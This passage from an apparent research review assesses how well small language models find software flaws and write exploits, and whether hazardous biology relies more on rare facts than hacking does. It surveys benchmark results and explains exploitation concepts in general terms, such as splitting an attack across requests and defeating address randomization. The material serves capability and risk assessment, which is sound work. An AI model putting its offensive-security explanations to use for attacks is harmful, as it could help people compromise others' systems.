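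A third test used harmless code. A short program appeared to put a user's text into a database query, a classic weakness, but it discarded the text first. The model gpt-oss-20b traced this correctly, while gpt-oss-120b and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not. Fort describes the results as close to inverse scaling, meaning that smaller models did better. One snippet is weak evidence for that, especially since he says it was almost certainly in large models' training data, and DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion parameters, also got it right.

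#### Reasoning about an exploit

Fort also asked seven of the models how an attacker might exploit the FreeBSD flaw. All of them produced a plausible plan, although gpt-oss-20b invented some system functions. He credits them with recognizing that two common protections wouldn't stop the attack, but he had already given them the relevant facts about both in his prompt.

He then gave the other models a problem that Mythos had solved. The attack needed more than 1,000 bytes but the flaw left room for about 304, so Mythos had split the attack across 15 network requests. None of the other models proposed this, though several suggested different ways around the limit. Nobody ran any of the plans, so the test shows that these models can discuss exploitation sensibly, but not that they can write a working exploit.

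#### The same function after the repair

After Fort published his results, a reader showed gpt-oss-20b the repaired FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort then ran six models three times each on both the flawed and repaired versions. All six flagged the flawed version every time, but only gpt-oss-120b cleared the repaired version every time. gpt-oss-20b reported a vulnerability in the repaired version in all three runs, so its original success is almost no evidence that it understood the flaw.

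A better harness changed this. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a scanner called nano-analyzer, which has a model write a briefing on a file, look for flaws in the file, and then review its findings skeptically over several rounds, during which it can search the rest of the codebase. Fort tested it on the whole 1,653-line file instead of the isolated function. The two experiments had three models in common.

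| Model | Isolated function: flaw found | Isolated function: repair accepted | Scanner: flaw found | Scanner: repair accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

With the scanner, gpt-oss-20b stopped flagging the repaired code and missed the real flaw in only one run. Three runs per test is very few, but a change from zero to three correct runs on the repaired code is hard to dismiss, and it supports Fort's view that the system around a model matters a lot. Qwen3 32B did less well with the scanner, missing the flaw in two of three runs.

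### Do fine-tuned models understand the flaw?

Flawed code and its repair may differ by a single line, so a model that only reacts to dangerous-looking code will flag both.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, used such pairs to study five models with 6.7 to 8 billion parameters. They collected about 24,700 vulnerable C and C++ functions from public records of security fixes and built two datasets around them. The harmless examples are repaired versions of the same functions in one dataset and unrelated functions in the other. They fine-tuned each model on each dataset and tested it on both.

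The table shows Qwen3-8B's results when it answered without writing out its reasoning. The last column is the share of answers that would be right if the test contained equal numbers of flawed and harmless functions, so guessing would score 50 percent.

| Harmless examples in training | Harmless examples in the test | Flawed functions flagged | Harmless functions flagged | Right on an even mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
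| Unrelated functions | Unrelated functions | 84% | 23% | 81% |
| Unrelated functions | Repaired functions | 97% | 94% | 52% |
| Repaired functions | Repaired functions | 72% | 62% | 55% |

The model can hardly tell a flawed function from the repaired version of the same function, though it looks competent when the harmless functions are unrelated to the flawed ones. The other four models behaved similarly. After training on unrelated functions, all five flagged 94 to 95 percent of the repaired functions as flawed.

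That figure may exaggerate the problem. The two datasets contain the same vulnerable functions, and the researchers ran the models without randomness, so Qwen3-8B should have caught the same share of vulnerable functions in both tests if the test sets matched. It caught 84 percent in one and 97 percent in the other. The most likely reason is that the researchers split the datasets separately, so many vulnerable functions in the repair test had appeared in the training data labeled as vulnerable. A model that had memorized them would also flag their near-identical repairs.

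The last row of the table doesn't have this weakness, because the researchers kept each function and its repaired version together in either the training set or the test set. It is the fairest measure of whether training can teach a small model to tell vulnerable code from repaired code, and the result of 55 percent is not much better than guessing.

#### Reasoning makes the models more cautious

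Huang and colleagues also trained versions that explain their reasoning before answering, using explanations written by a larger model that knew the right answers. When trained on unrelated functions, these versions flagged only 40 to 65 percent of repaired functions as vulnerable, which at first looks like a clear improvement.

Reasoning mostly made the models less likely to flag any function, so they raised fewer false alarms but also missed many more real flaws. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 97 percent of flawed functions and 94 percent of repaired ones without reasoning, and 69 and 65 percent with it. The gap between the two rates, which shows how well a model tells flawed code from repaired code, grew by only about two points. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, it didn't grow at all.

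Reasoning made the models less sensitive to irrelevant details. The researchers renamed variables and added comments, blank space and code that never runs, none of which affects whether a function is vulnerable. These changes lowered the F1 score, which reflects both missed flaws and false alarms, by about 4 to 7 points for models without reasoning and by at most slightly more than one point for models with it. The models without reasoning were evidently relying partly on how the code looked.

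Some of the models' apparent mistakes may be errors in the data. Huang and colleagues say only that more than half of the labels in each of their sources are accurate. A security fix often changes several functions, and a model that correctly classifies one of them as harmless loses a point if the dataset labels it vulnerable. The scores could therefore considerably understate the models' skill.

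#### A cleaner test with the same result

In *Calibration Without Comprehension*, Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026) reduced this problem by having two people check every example. Their test pairs each of 417 flaws from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, with its repair. It includes any related functions and definitions a flaw depends on. They tested eight models without extra training, six of them with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

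CodeLlama 7B had the best overall score, 52.1 percent, on a test where guessing scores 50 percent. A lead that small could easily be due to chance. The results on flaws from before 2025 show that models scoring near 50 percent can behave very differently.

| Model | Flawed code flagged | Repaired code cleared | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 96.1% | 4.5% | 100.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 84.4% | 16.6% | 101.0 |
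| CodeLlama 7B | 75.9% | 21.2% | 97.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.2% | 68.2% | 99.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.7% | 93.6% | 99.3 |

If a model labeled a fixed share of examples as flawed regardless of the code, its accuracy on the flawed versions and its accuracy on the safe versions would add up to 100%. All five models come close to that total. DeepSeek-R1 7B labels nearly everything flawed and GPT-4.1-mini labels nearly everything safe, and neither seems to respond to the difference between the versions. Telling the models which kind of flaw to check for didn't help on average.

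Zibaeirad and Vieira then fine-tuned three models on five public datasets. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 rose from 12 percent to as much as 50, mainly because training taught it to give an answer. It had originally declined to answer most questions, which counted as errors. Llama 3.1 8B started at 50.6 percent and got worse with every dataset. With one of them, it almost stopped giving usable answers and scored 1.3 percent.

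Both the small and the larger models performed at chance, so these results show little about how shrinking a model affects its ability to find vulnerabilities. None of the models had tools or instructions to reason step by step, and all predate 2026. Larger models can evidently distinguish flawed code from repaired code in at least some cases, since gpt-oss-120b did so every time with the FreeBSD function.

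### Why false alarms matter

Even a detector much better than these can be nearly useless on a whole codebase, because most code isn't vulnerable. Suppose one function in 1,000 is flawed, and a detector catches 90 percent of flawed functions and wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless ones. In 100,000 functions, 100 are flawed, and the detector catches 90 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless functions, so only 90 of its 5,085 warnings, or 1.8 percent, are right.

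In general, if b is the share of functions that are flawed, r the share of flawed functions that the detector catches, and f the share of harmless functions that it flags,

share of warnings that are right = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

For half the warnings in this example to be right, the detector would have to flag fewer than one in 1,100 harmless functions. Qwen3-8B flagged 23 percent of unrelated harmless functions in its best test. At that rate, about one warning in 270 would be right. Unrelated functions are the appropriate comparison because a scanner mostly reads ordinary code and only occasionally reads a recent repair. A specialized detector such as White-Basilisk, which has only 200 million parameters, would be small enough to run on every function, but false alarms increase with the number of harmless functions scanned.

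A second check can help a lot. If it keeps 90 percent of the real flaws and removes 95 percent of the false alarms, 81 of the remaining 331 warnings are correct, or about one in four. This assumes the second check makes different mistakes from the first. If the same model does both checks, it may repeat its error, as gpt-oss-20b did when it flagged the repaired function all three times.

False alarms are a bigger problem for defenders, who need someone to read each report, than for attackers who can turn candidate flaws into working exploits and try them. Those attackers need only one real flaw and can discard the rest automatically.

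### Locating a described kind of flaw

Cisco's Antares models have a task that avoids much of this difficulty. *Antares* (Vijay, Priyanshu et al., 2026) tests versions with 350 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. Each model gets a general description of a category of weakness, such as mishandled file paths. It can run up to 15 commands to search and read a program's files, and then must list the files that contain the weakness.

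The test has 500 tasks from 290 real codebases. The researchers score each list by precision, which is the share of submitted files that are right, and recall, which is the share of the right files that the model submitted. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In one task, two files contained the flaw. GPT-5.5 submitted one of them and one wrong file, so its precision, recall and F1 were all 0.5. Antares followed an outdated file to the code that had replaced it and submitted both correct files. The main scores are averages over all 500 tasks.

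| Model | Parameters | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | Unpublished | 0.310 | 0.221 | 0.229 |
| Antares-3B | 3 billion | 0.303 | 0.221 | 0.223 |
| GPT-5.5, default effort | Unpublished | 0.305 | 0.211 | 0.221 |
| Antares-1B | 1 billion | 0.262 | 0.224 | 0.209 |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 0.226 | 0.186 | 0.186 |
| Antares-350M | 350 million | 0.136 | 0.178 | 0.135 |
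| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 0.131 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 billion | 0.116 | 0.088 | 0.091 |
| Semgrep | Not a language model | 0.091 | 0.155 | 0.086 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | 0.058 | 0.039 | 0.043 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 8 billion | 0.039 | 0.034 | 0.034 |

Antares-3B matched GPT-5.5, and Antares-1B beat GLM-5.2, an open model more than 700 times its size. Small models without this training did badly. Qwen3.5-9B scored 47 percent as high as the 27-billion-parameter version, and Gemma 4 E4B scored 34 percent as high as Gemma 4 31B. Both small models scored lower than Semgrep, a conventional tool that searches code for hand-written patterns. Antares-1B scored almost five times as high as Qwen3.5-9B, which strongly supports the training view.

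Among models with the same training, larger ones score higher, but the gains shrink as size increases. Antares-350M reached 61 percent of Antares-3B's score, and Antares-1B reached 94 percent. Antares-350M used nearly all of its commands to search and submitted about four files per task, while Antares-3B read more of what it found and submitted about two. Vijay and colleagues suggest that the smaller models submit more files because they are less able to check them.

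#### How fair is the comparison?

Cisco built both the models and the test, as Help Net Security notes, and it trained Antares in the same kind of harness it used for testing. Cisco's researchers say none of the codebases used for reinforcement learning overlap with the test. But the other models were using an unfamiliar harness, and some of their scores are suspiciously low. GPT-5 scored 0.048, half the score of the smaller GPT-5 Mini.

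The same report gives an example of how much a harness can affect scores. On a related test of finding the files behind ordinary bug reports, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored under 1 percent in one harness and 80 percent on a similar set of tasks in another.

When Vijay and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 use its own harness with no limit on commands, it scored 0.284 on the vulnerability test, well above every model in the table. They also tuned the harness for Antares-3B and allowed it 25 commands, which raised its score to 0.235. That is 83 percent of the larger model's score, which is impressive but doesn't match the best models.

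The untrained versions of the Antares models scored almost zero, partly because they produced nonsense in the agent loop. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning the format rather than learning about security, as with the software engineering model that couldn't use the CTF harness.

#### Cheap searches

Antares-3B's cost advantage is clearer. Vijay and colleagues estimate that it can complete all 500 tasks in about 15 minutes for under a dollar, using one rented server graphics processor. GLM-5.2 took about 50 minutes and cost $12.50, and GPT-5.5 took about five hours and cost $141. Claude Opus 4.6 in its own harness cost about $1,658. Cisco's *Antares-350M* (2026) puts the time for the smallest model at about 11 minutes on the same hardware.

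However, the model that matched GPT-5.5 isn't publicly available. Cisco released the two smaller models in July 2026. Help Net Security reported that the 3B model would follow, but The Decoder's *Cisco bets its small open cybersecurity models can outperform GPT-5.5* reported that Cisco was keeping it for its own products, and the technical report confirms that it is for internal use. Axios' *Cisco open-sources AI models for bug hunting* (2026) relayed Cisco's claim that its models performed similarly to GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2. This claim is reasonable for Antares-1B, but not for Antares-350M.

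#### What the models have learned

Antares seems to have learned a way of searching that also works outside security. On 500 tasks of finding the files behind ordinary bug reports, Antares-3B scored 66.5 percent without any training on bug reports, while a 4-billion-parameter model trained for such tasks scored 68.5 percent. This is a better example of skills carrying over than the privilege escalation results. It also supports the procedure view, because knowing about security weaknesses would not help much with ordinary bugs.

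Antares's advantage depends on the size of the codebase. On the 20 tasks with less than 100 kilobytes of code, Antares-1B scored 0.843, higher than any other model. On the 223 tasks with more than 10 megabytes, every model did badly, and GPT-5.5 scored higher than Antares. In large codebases, suspicious-looking patterns appear in many harmless places, and Vijay and colleagues found that models often pick plausible files without recognizing which one contains the real flaw. Letting GPT-5.5 search with 30 commands instead of 15 improved its results slightly, but letting it use 100 made them much worse.

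Antares may have the same weakness as the detectors that Huang and colleagues studied. If the description says that a program mishandles file paths, a model can do fairly well by looking for code that handles them, whether or not it can see what is wrong with that code. Antares's developers found that these flaws were relatively easy to find because such code is easy to recognize, while leaks of private information, which can happen almost anywhere, were hard for every model.

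The test can't show how often Antares-1B raises false alarms, because every codebase in it contains the flaw that the model is looking for. The benchmark has a second part with repaired code, where the right answer is that there is nothing to find, but Vijay and colleagues did not run it. Antares-1B named at least one file in 99.4 percent of tasks. If it does the same on repaired code, it will produce a false alarm almost every time. That would matter most to someone using Cisco's software to check a program for many kinds of flaw at once, since the program will not contain most of them.

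### Discovering unknown flaws

To discover an unknown flaw, a model has to work without being given an isolated function or a description of the flaw. Fort tried this by running nano-analyzer on the entire FreeBSD kernel, which has about 7.5 million lines of code. The scanner feeds the model one file at a time, so a cheap model can cover the whole codebase without deciding where to look. The full scan took ten hours, and all his experiments, including a similar scan of OpenBSD, cost less than $100 in total.

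The model was gpt-5.4-nano, the smallest that OpenAI offered, though Fort gives no parameter count. It was so bad at following format instructions that he had to write extensive software to interpret its answers. It still produced hundreds of findings that passed its own review. Fort used AI coding assistants to help him examine the 30 to 40 findings it rated highest.

Some of the findings were real. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed a bug in the same part of the system as the flaw Mythos had found. Another was a memory error that appears to have been in the networking code for about 26 years. The FreeBSD security team was still investigating how serious that error was when Fort published his account. He doesn't report how many of the findings he examined were false, so readers can't calculate how often the scanner was right.

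This is real discovery, but the model had considerable help. The scanner's prompts contained examples of common memory errors, so people had supplied some of the security knowledge and chosen which kinds of flaw to look for. People and other AI tools then separated the real bugs from the false ones. When Fort tried the method on 15 OpenSSL flaws that AISLE had found earlier, it reliably detected only a handful, and he expects it to miss many complex logic errors.

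The researchers then gave open models the file that contained the 26-year-old bug, and gpt-oss-20b found the bug in all three runs. This suggests the original discovery didn't depend on anything special about OpenAI's model. But by then the researchers knew which file to use, and they had chosen a bug that a cheap model had already detected. They also don't report testing the models on a repaired version of the file, an important check given gpt-oss-20b's earlier record.

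Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) come closer to claiming that small models can discover new vulnerabilities. In *Distilling Lightweight Language Models for C/C++ Vulnerabilities*, they describe FineSec, a method that trains compact models to imitate the judgments of a much larger one, such as GPT-4o. They report that these models found vulnerabilities that existing datasets had not labeled, and that manual inspection identified more than nine "previously undocumented vulnerability patterns". However, the software's developers may already know about a flaw that a dataset doesn't label, and incomplete labels are common in this field. Confirmation from the developers, which Fort obtained for one of his FreeBSD bugs, would be much stronger evidence.

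None of these studies shows a model known to have fewer than ten billion parameters finding a previously unknown flaw unaided. Testing whether one can may be fairly easy, since nano-analyzer is free to use and could run with a smaller model. To make the result convincing, researchers would have to report every candidate flaw the model produced, how many were false, and how much of the sorting people or other tools did.

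## Writing exploits that work

In the main study of whether a small model can learn to write exploits for known software flaws, another language model read and graded the exploits, but nobody ran them.

Exploits are harder to score than claims to have found a flaw. Researchers can check such a claim against a known answer, usually the code that the developers later repaired. Many different programs could exploit the same flaw, so an exploit can't be checked against a single right answer, and one that looks correct can still fail. If the distance it uses between two pieces of data in memory is wrong by a few bytes, the target may simply crash.

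### Text, crashes and control

Researchers grade exploits in three main ways, which prove very different things.

| Grade | What the model has to produce | How researchers check it |
|---|---|---|
| Graded text | A convincing exploit in writing | A person or another model reads it |
| Reproduced crash | An input that triggers the flaw | They run it on the flawed and repaired versions of the program |
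| Control of the target | An exploit that runs the attacker's own code | They run it and look for a secret that only a successful attack could reach |

A crash shows that the model has reached the flaw. To take over the machine, an attacker usually has to turn the crash into a way to read or change chosen parts of memory, and then into a way to run code. Large models can fail at this point too. In 2026 tests by the security company Forescout, three open models, including a version of Qwen3.5 with 397 billion parameters, found the flaw in a simple program but wrote exploits that only crashed it.

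Small models have taken control of targets in some tests. PrivEsc-LLM 4B took control of most of its test machines, but it could do so using leftover passwords and insecure settings, without having to work out how a program arranges its memory.

### An 8B model graded on its writing

In *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models public information about known flaws and asked for a complete exploit for each. (CVE is the public catalog that numbers known flaws.) The test covers 46 remote-code-execution flaws, which let an attacker run code on someone else's machine, and 22 path-traversal flaws, which let an attacker reach files outside the folder a program is supposed to expose.

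The researchers also had Kimi K2.5, a larger open model, rewrite exploits for about 4,500 other flaws to be clearer and more complete, then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the rewritten exploits. GPT-5.2 then compared every draft with a published exploit and scored it on eight criteria, for a maximum of 26 points. One of these, targeting accuracy, is worth 5 points and measures whether the draft attacks the specific flaw in the right way.

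| Model | Remote code execution: total | Remote code execution: targeting | Path traversal: total | Path traversal: targeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 16.96 | 2.99 | 18.53 | 3.16 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.21 | 1.91 | 16.12 | 2.53 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 9.38 | 1.03 | 10.18 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4o | 7.09 | 0.97 | 12.33 | 1.83 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.58 | 0.77 | 13.53 | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.21 | 0.84 | 9.84 | 1.49 |

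Fine-tuning raised the 8B model's total on remote code execution by 43 percent, which put it above GPT-4o, but lowered its total on path traversal by a quarter.

Over half of the 2.80-point improvement came from two criteria, safety and reproducibility, that have little to do with whether the exploits would work. A draft scores higher on safety if it avoids damaging the target, which matters to a professional tester but not to a criminal. Targeting accuracy rose by only 0.26 points.

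The targeting scores suggest that most of the drafts would have failed. A draft that attacks the right kind of flaw in a generic way earns about 2.75 of the 5 points, and the fine-tuned model averaged 1.03. At that average, at most about a fifth of its drafts could have earned full marks. An exploit can work without full marks, so more than a fifth might have worked, but the scores give little reason to think that many did.

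Two features of the scoring also make the models hard to compare. Chen and colleagues discarded answers in the wrong format and allowed up to ten tries to get a usable one, so the averages leave out formatting errors, a common failure in small models. The scores also depend on how often a model refuses. GPT-5 scored only 4.10 on remote code execution, below the untrained 8B model, probably because it often refused. A refusal earns zero on seven criteria but can still earn points on the eighth, checking whether the attack succeeded, which accounted for more than half of GPT-5's total.

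The study shows only that fine-tuning taught an 8B model to write exploit drafts that GPT-5.2 rates as more complete and better organized. It doesn't show how many of the drafts work. Chen and colleagues recommend that future studies test exploits mainly by running them and use a model's ratings as a supplement.

#### Why path traversal got worse

Chen and colleagues suggest that path-traversal attacks tend to follow simple patterns that a model can memorize, while remote code execution requires the model to connect several steps. They also noticed that some badly configured training runs, in which the model overfitted its examples, had the opposite effect and improved path traversal but worsened remote code execution.

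The scores before training fit this explanation. Qwen3-8B's targeting score was 81 percent of Qwen3-235B's on path traversal but only 40 percent on remote code execution. A small model may well learn the simple patterns because they are so common in training data. Its lower scores on the harder flaws could reflect weaker reasoning, but they could also reflect less memorization. The test flaws date from 2000 to 2025 and have published exploits, some of which a larger model may have partly memorized.

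### What Forescout's figures compare

Forescout reported in 2025 that 93 percent of models failed at exploit development, and in 2026 that half could write a working exploit. The two figures describe different tasks, so the difference between them does not measure improvement over the year.

Both tasks come from a hacking practice site. In the easier one, a program copies the user's input without checking its length. In the harder one, an unsafe print command lets the user's input reveal and alter the program's memory. The "half" refers to the easier task. The 93 percent is the failure rate on the harder task, including models that never attempted it because they had failed the easier one.

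| Task | Succeeded in 2025 | Succeeded in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Easier exploit | 15 of 44 (34%) | 4 of 8 (50%) |
| Harder exploit | 3 of 44 (7%) | 2 of 8 (25%) |

Forescout says it studied more than 50 models in 2025, but it couldn't properly test 12 of those it collected from criminal forums, and its percentages match a total of 44, the number of models with full results. Infosecurity Magazine gave the figure of 50 models for the 2026 research, but Forescout tested only eight new models for it. Forescout chose these eight partly because earlier versions had done well, so even the table overstates the progress of models in general. The table also understates progress in another way, because a researcher guided each model through the exploit and corrected its errors in 2025, while the models worked alone as agents in 2026.

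The 2026 test included no small models, so it provides no evidence that they improved. Judging by their names and file sizes, nine of the 16 open models in the 2025 test had fewer than ten billion parameters, although three of the nine were differently compressed copies of the same 7B model. The nine ranged from a tiny model derived from GPT-2 to 7B models fine-tuned on security topics.

None of the nine smaller models wrote a working exploit, even for the easier task. The seven larger open models, which had up to 72 billion parameters, also failed, so the result can't be used to measure how much small size hurts performance. Four of the 16 models produced correct fragments scattered across several attempts, and two of those four were copies of the 7B model. Forescout thinks an attacker would need considerable expertise to assemble the fragments into an exploit.

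### Benchmarks that run the exploit

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives an agent a program's source code and a short description of a flaw, and tests whether the agent can write an input that triggers the flaw. The input counts only if it crashes the flawed version and not the repaired one, which rules out the kind of false alarm that small models raise when they judge source code. The benchmark has 1,507 past flaws from 188 projects.

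GPT-5 solved 22.0 percent of the tasks with reasoning enabled and 7.7 percent without it. Models specialized for software engineering solved at most 2.0 percent. Wang and colleagues don't identify any small model in their main results. A small model without special training would probably score close to zero, though trouble with the harness might be part of the reason.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), which has the same lead author as CyberGym, tests the next step in an attack. It gives the agent an input that already triggers the flaw and asks for an exploit that takes control. The 898 tasks involve ordinary programs, the JavaScript engine in Chromium-based browsers, and the Linux kernel. To succeed, an agent must capture a secret that it can reach only by running unauthorized code. A second agent then checks that it used the intended flaw.

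None of the seven models in the ExploitGym tests is small. Most of their developers don't publish parameter counts, so it's uncertain which is the smallest. GLM-5.1 did worst, and its successor GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters.

| Model | Solved with defenses off | Still solved with defenses on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |
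| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 |

These counts slightly understate what the agents can do. Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 secrets, 69 of them through a flaw other than the intended one. Some of the flaws may also be impossible to exploit, since not every task in the benchmark has a known solution.

Even so, the steep drop from the strongest models to the rest suggests that small ones would do poorly. Successful runs averaged about 100 to 260 model calls, whereas Qwen3-8B often got stuck repeating itself within the 40 turns of its CTF tests. Extra time may not help a weaker model. When Wang and colleagues extended the limit to six hours, Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview kept solving new tasks. This is consistent with antirez's view of extra attempts, though one long attempt differs from many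 fresh ones.

### What an exploit writer has to remember

How much a model has to remember depends on what it can inspect. In Chen and colleagues' test, the models read about a flaw and the affected versions but had no copy of the software, so they had to recall or guess details such as which requests it accepts and where it keeps its files. A test like this probably exaggerates how much a model would need to remember in a real attack. Every model did better with more public information, especially when the researchers added structured details from the US government's National Vulnerability Database.

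An attacker with a copy of the target can look up most of those details. The program often reports its version, and its code shows what input it accepts. A debugger, which pauses a running program so that its memory can be inspected, shows where everything is stored. The memory layout can change with every build, so even the largest model can't rely on having memorized it. This part of exploit writing fits the procedure view well.

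A common defense puts code and data at random addresses each time the program starts, so an address from the attacker's copy will be wrong on the target. The attacker then has to make the target reveal an address, or guess part of one and keep trying. Some ExploitGym agents got past this defense by trial and error, which can be expensive. Chen and colleagues cite a project in which Anthropic spent about $4,000 on hundreds of runs against the Firefox browser and got two working exploits.

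The remaining knowledge a model must recall is mostly technique, such as how a certain kind of memory error can lead to control of the program. Methods for bypassing a particular modern defense probably appear in far fewer documents than the basic techniques. Some ExploitGym agents relied on known methods of this kind to escape the browser engine's protections. Nobody has measured how many of these methods a small model retains.

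An exploit can fail because the model uses a technique it remembers without checking that it suits the target. In Forescout's 2025 tests, many models tried to solve the harder task with a well-known method that works only when a program calls the same function more than once. The source code showed that this program didn't, and the researchers had to steer the models away from the method.

Attacks on the Linux kernel are difficult partly because they often lack the consistent feedback that Chacko and colleagues think guides agents in hacking puzzles. Other processes disturb the memory layout, some flaws depend on timing that the attacker can't fully control, and a crash leaves little information behind. Only Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved more than one of the 193 kernel tasks.

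CyberGym could help separate missing information from missing skill in small models. Its four levels range from giving the agent only the source code to also giving it a description of the flaw, the location of the crash and the developers' patch. If an 8B model with hacking training improved sharply at the higher levels, its main obstacle would have been missing information about the flaw. If it still failed even with the patch, the harder part would be turning that information into an input that triggers the flaw.

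## Whether biology depends more on memorized facts

The hypothesis that hazardous biology requires more rare facts than hacking predicts that, going from a large model to a small one,

share retained in hacking > share retained in hazardous biology

The hypothesis fails if the biology share equals or exceeds the hacking share on tasks of similar difficulty. A higher hacking share alone would not confirm it, because biology tasks might also require harder reasoning. Researchers can check this by giving the small model the facts it lacks. If missing facts are the problem, its biology scores should rise more than its hacking scores.

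There is fairly good evidence that shrinking a model reduces its knowledge of facts more than its skills, but much weaker evidence that biology requires more rare facts than hacking does.

### How many facts fit in a small model

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual knowledge a model can store. They trained models on biographies of invented people, each with details such as a birth date, a university and an employer. Because they drew most of these details at random, a model couldn't work them out from anything else it knew, and the researchers could calculate how many bits it needed to record them. Models of many sizes and designs stored about 2 bits per parameter if they met each fact 1,000 times in training. For a model with 4 billion parameters, that gives

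4 billion × 2 bits = 8 billion bits = 1 gigabyte

Rarer facts and heavy compression both lower this figure.

| Condition | Bits per parameter | Capacity of a 4-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Each fact met 1,000 times | 2 | 1 gigabyte |
| Same, compressed to 8 bits per parameter | 2 | 1 gigabyte |
| Each fact met 100 times | 1 | 0.5 gigabytes |
| Met 1,000 times, compressed to 4 bits per parameter | 0.7 | 0.35 gigabytes |

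Compression to four bits is common on laptops and phones, so the last row may be the most relevant. But Allen-Zhu and Li used only one compression method, applied after training, and models trained to withstand compression may keep more memorized facts.

Models retain rare facts even less well when the training text also contains a lot of junk. The researchers mixed seven parts of junk text with one part of useful text. The model's capacity for the useful facts fell 20-fold when each fact appeared 100 times in training, but only 1.3-fold when each appeared 1,000 times. Real training text also contains a lot that is irrelevant to any one field, so a standard hacking technique repeated in hundreds of tutorials should be retained much better than a laboratory detail that appears in a few papers. Marking the useful text, as a website's name at the top of a page would, reduced the 20-fold loss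 to a twofold one.

Small models lack rare facts because their developers train them on a broad mix of text in which those facts appear too seldom, not because the models have no room for them. Suppose a field has 100,000 specialist facts and each takes 50 bits to record. They would take up 5 million bits, less than a tenth of 1 percent of the capacity of a 4-billion-parameter model. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, so such a model could in principle hold more than half of that. The storage argument therefore applies to general-purpose models as developers release them, and it gives much less reassurance about a small model trained on one field.

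### Do facts shrink faster than skills?

Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, compared factual questions with programming. The computation needed to train a model is roughly

computation = 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

so a developer with a fixed budget can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. The researchers trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine budgets and looked for the best size for each skill. Factual questions favored larger models, and programming favored more text. Developers should therefore find it easier to make up for a model's small size in programming, by training it for longer, than in factual knowledge.

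The difference could have come from the training text, which contained about three times as many fact-rich documents as documents with code. The researchers tested this by varying the proportions. The best model size for each skill increased as that skill's share of the text grew, but at equal shares it was still larger for factual questions than for programming. They could run this test only at the smallest budget.

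It is also unclear whether hacking resembles the programming in these tests. The best model size was larger for tests that covered several programming languages than for tests of Python alone. Roberts and colleagues suspect that small models struggle to compress the rarer languages, though they didn't have enough suitable tests to confirm it. Attackers deal with many unusual tools and file formats, so parts of hacking may be more like a rare language than like Python. The researchers also scored models on the probability they gave to the correct answer, without running any code, so the scores don't reflect an agent's ability to recover from errors.

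*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) adds evidence from models that people actually use. Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, on facts such as the year a little-known museum opened or the field of a rarely cited computer scientist. Across 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of size, which accounted for 91 percent of the variation in scores. For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted accuracy better than active parameters did, which is another reason to classify models by total size.

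Newer models were hardly better at these questions than older ones of the same size. Accuracy rose by about 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. It would have risen by about 1.3 points a month if rare facts followed the "Densing Law", an estimate that the number of parameters needed for a given ability halves every three and a half months. Li accepts that estimate for skills such as reasoning, but argues that no improvement in training can compress a fact that a model can't derive from something else. If hacking is mostly skill, each new generation of small models should be better at it but recall about as many obscure facts as the last.

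The fit with size partly results from how Li chose the questions. He dropped any question that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one missed, reasoning that such questions were probably ambiguous. This also removes some real cases of small models knowing things that large ones don't. The study is a preprint by a single author at a company, and its questions are not about biology or hacking.

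Biology quizzes may not test facts this obscure either. According to the argument that Li responds to, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 can match a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on MMLU, a broad academic quiz. Roberts and colleagues used parts of the same quiz to measure knowledge. Small models have evidently caught up on fairly common knowledge, but whether they can catch up in hazardous biology depends on how rare its key facts are.

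### The hypothesis on a quiz

Biology and cybersecurity are easiest to compare on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, because the same models have answered both parts. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested three models on 1,520 biology questions and 2,225 cybersecurity questions, each with four possible answers.

| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65.5% | 42.9% |
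| Yi-34B | 76.3% | 45.8% |
| GPT-4 | 81.6% | 51.8% |

Subtracting the 25 percent expected from guessing gives Zephyr-7B's share of GPT-4's score:

biology: (65.5 − 25) / (81.6 − 25) = 72 percent

cybersecurity: (42.9 − 25) / (51.8 − 25) = 67 percent

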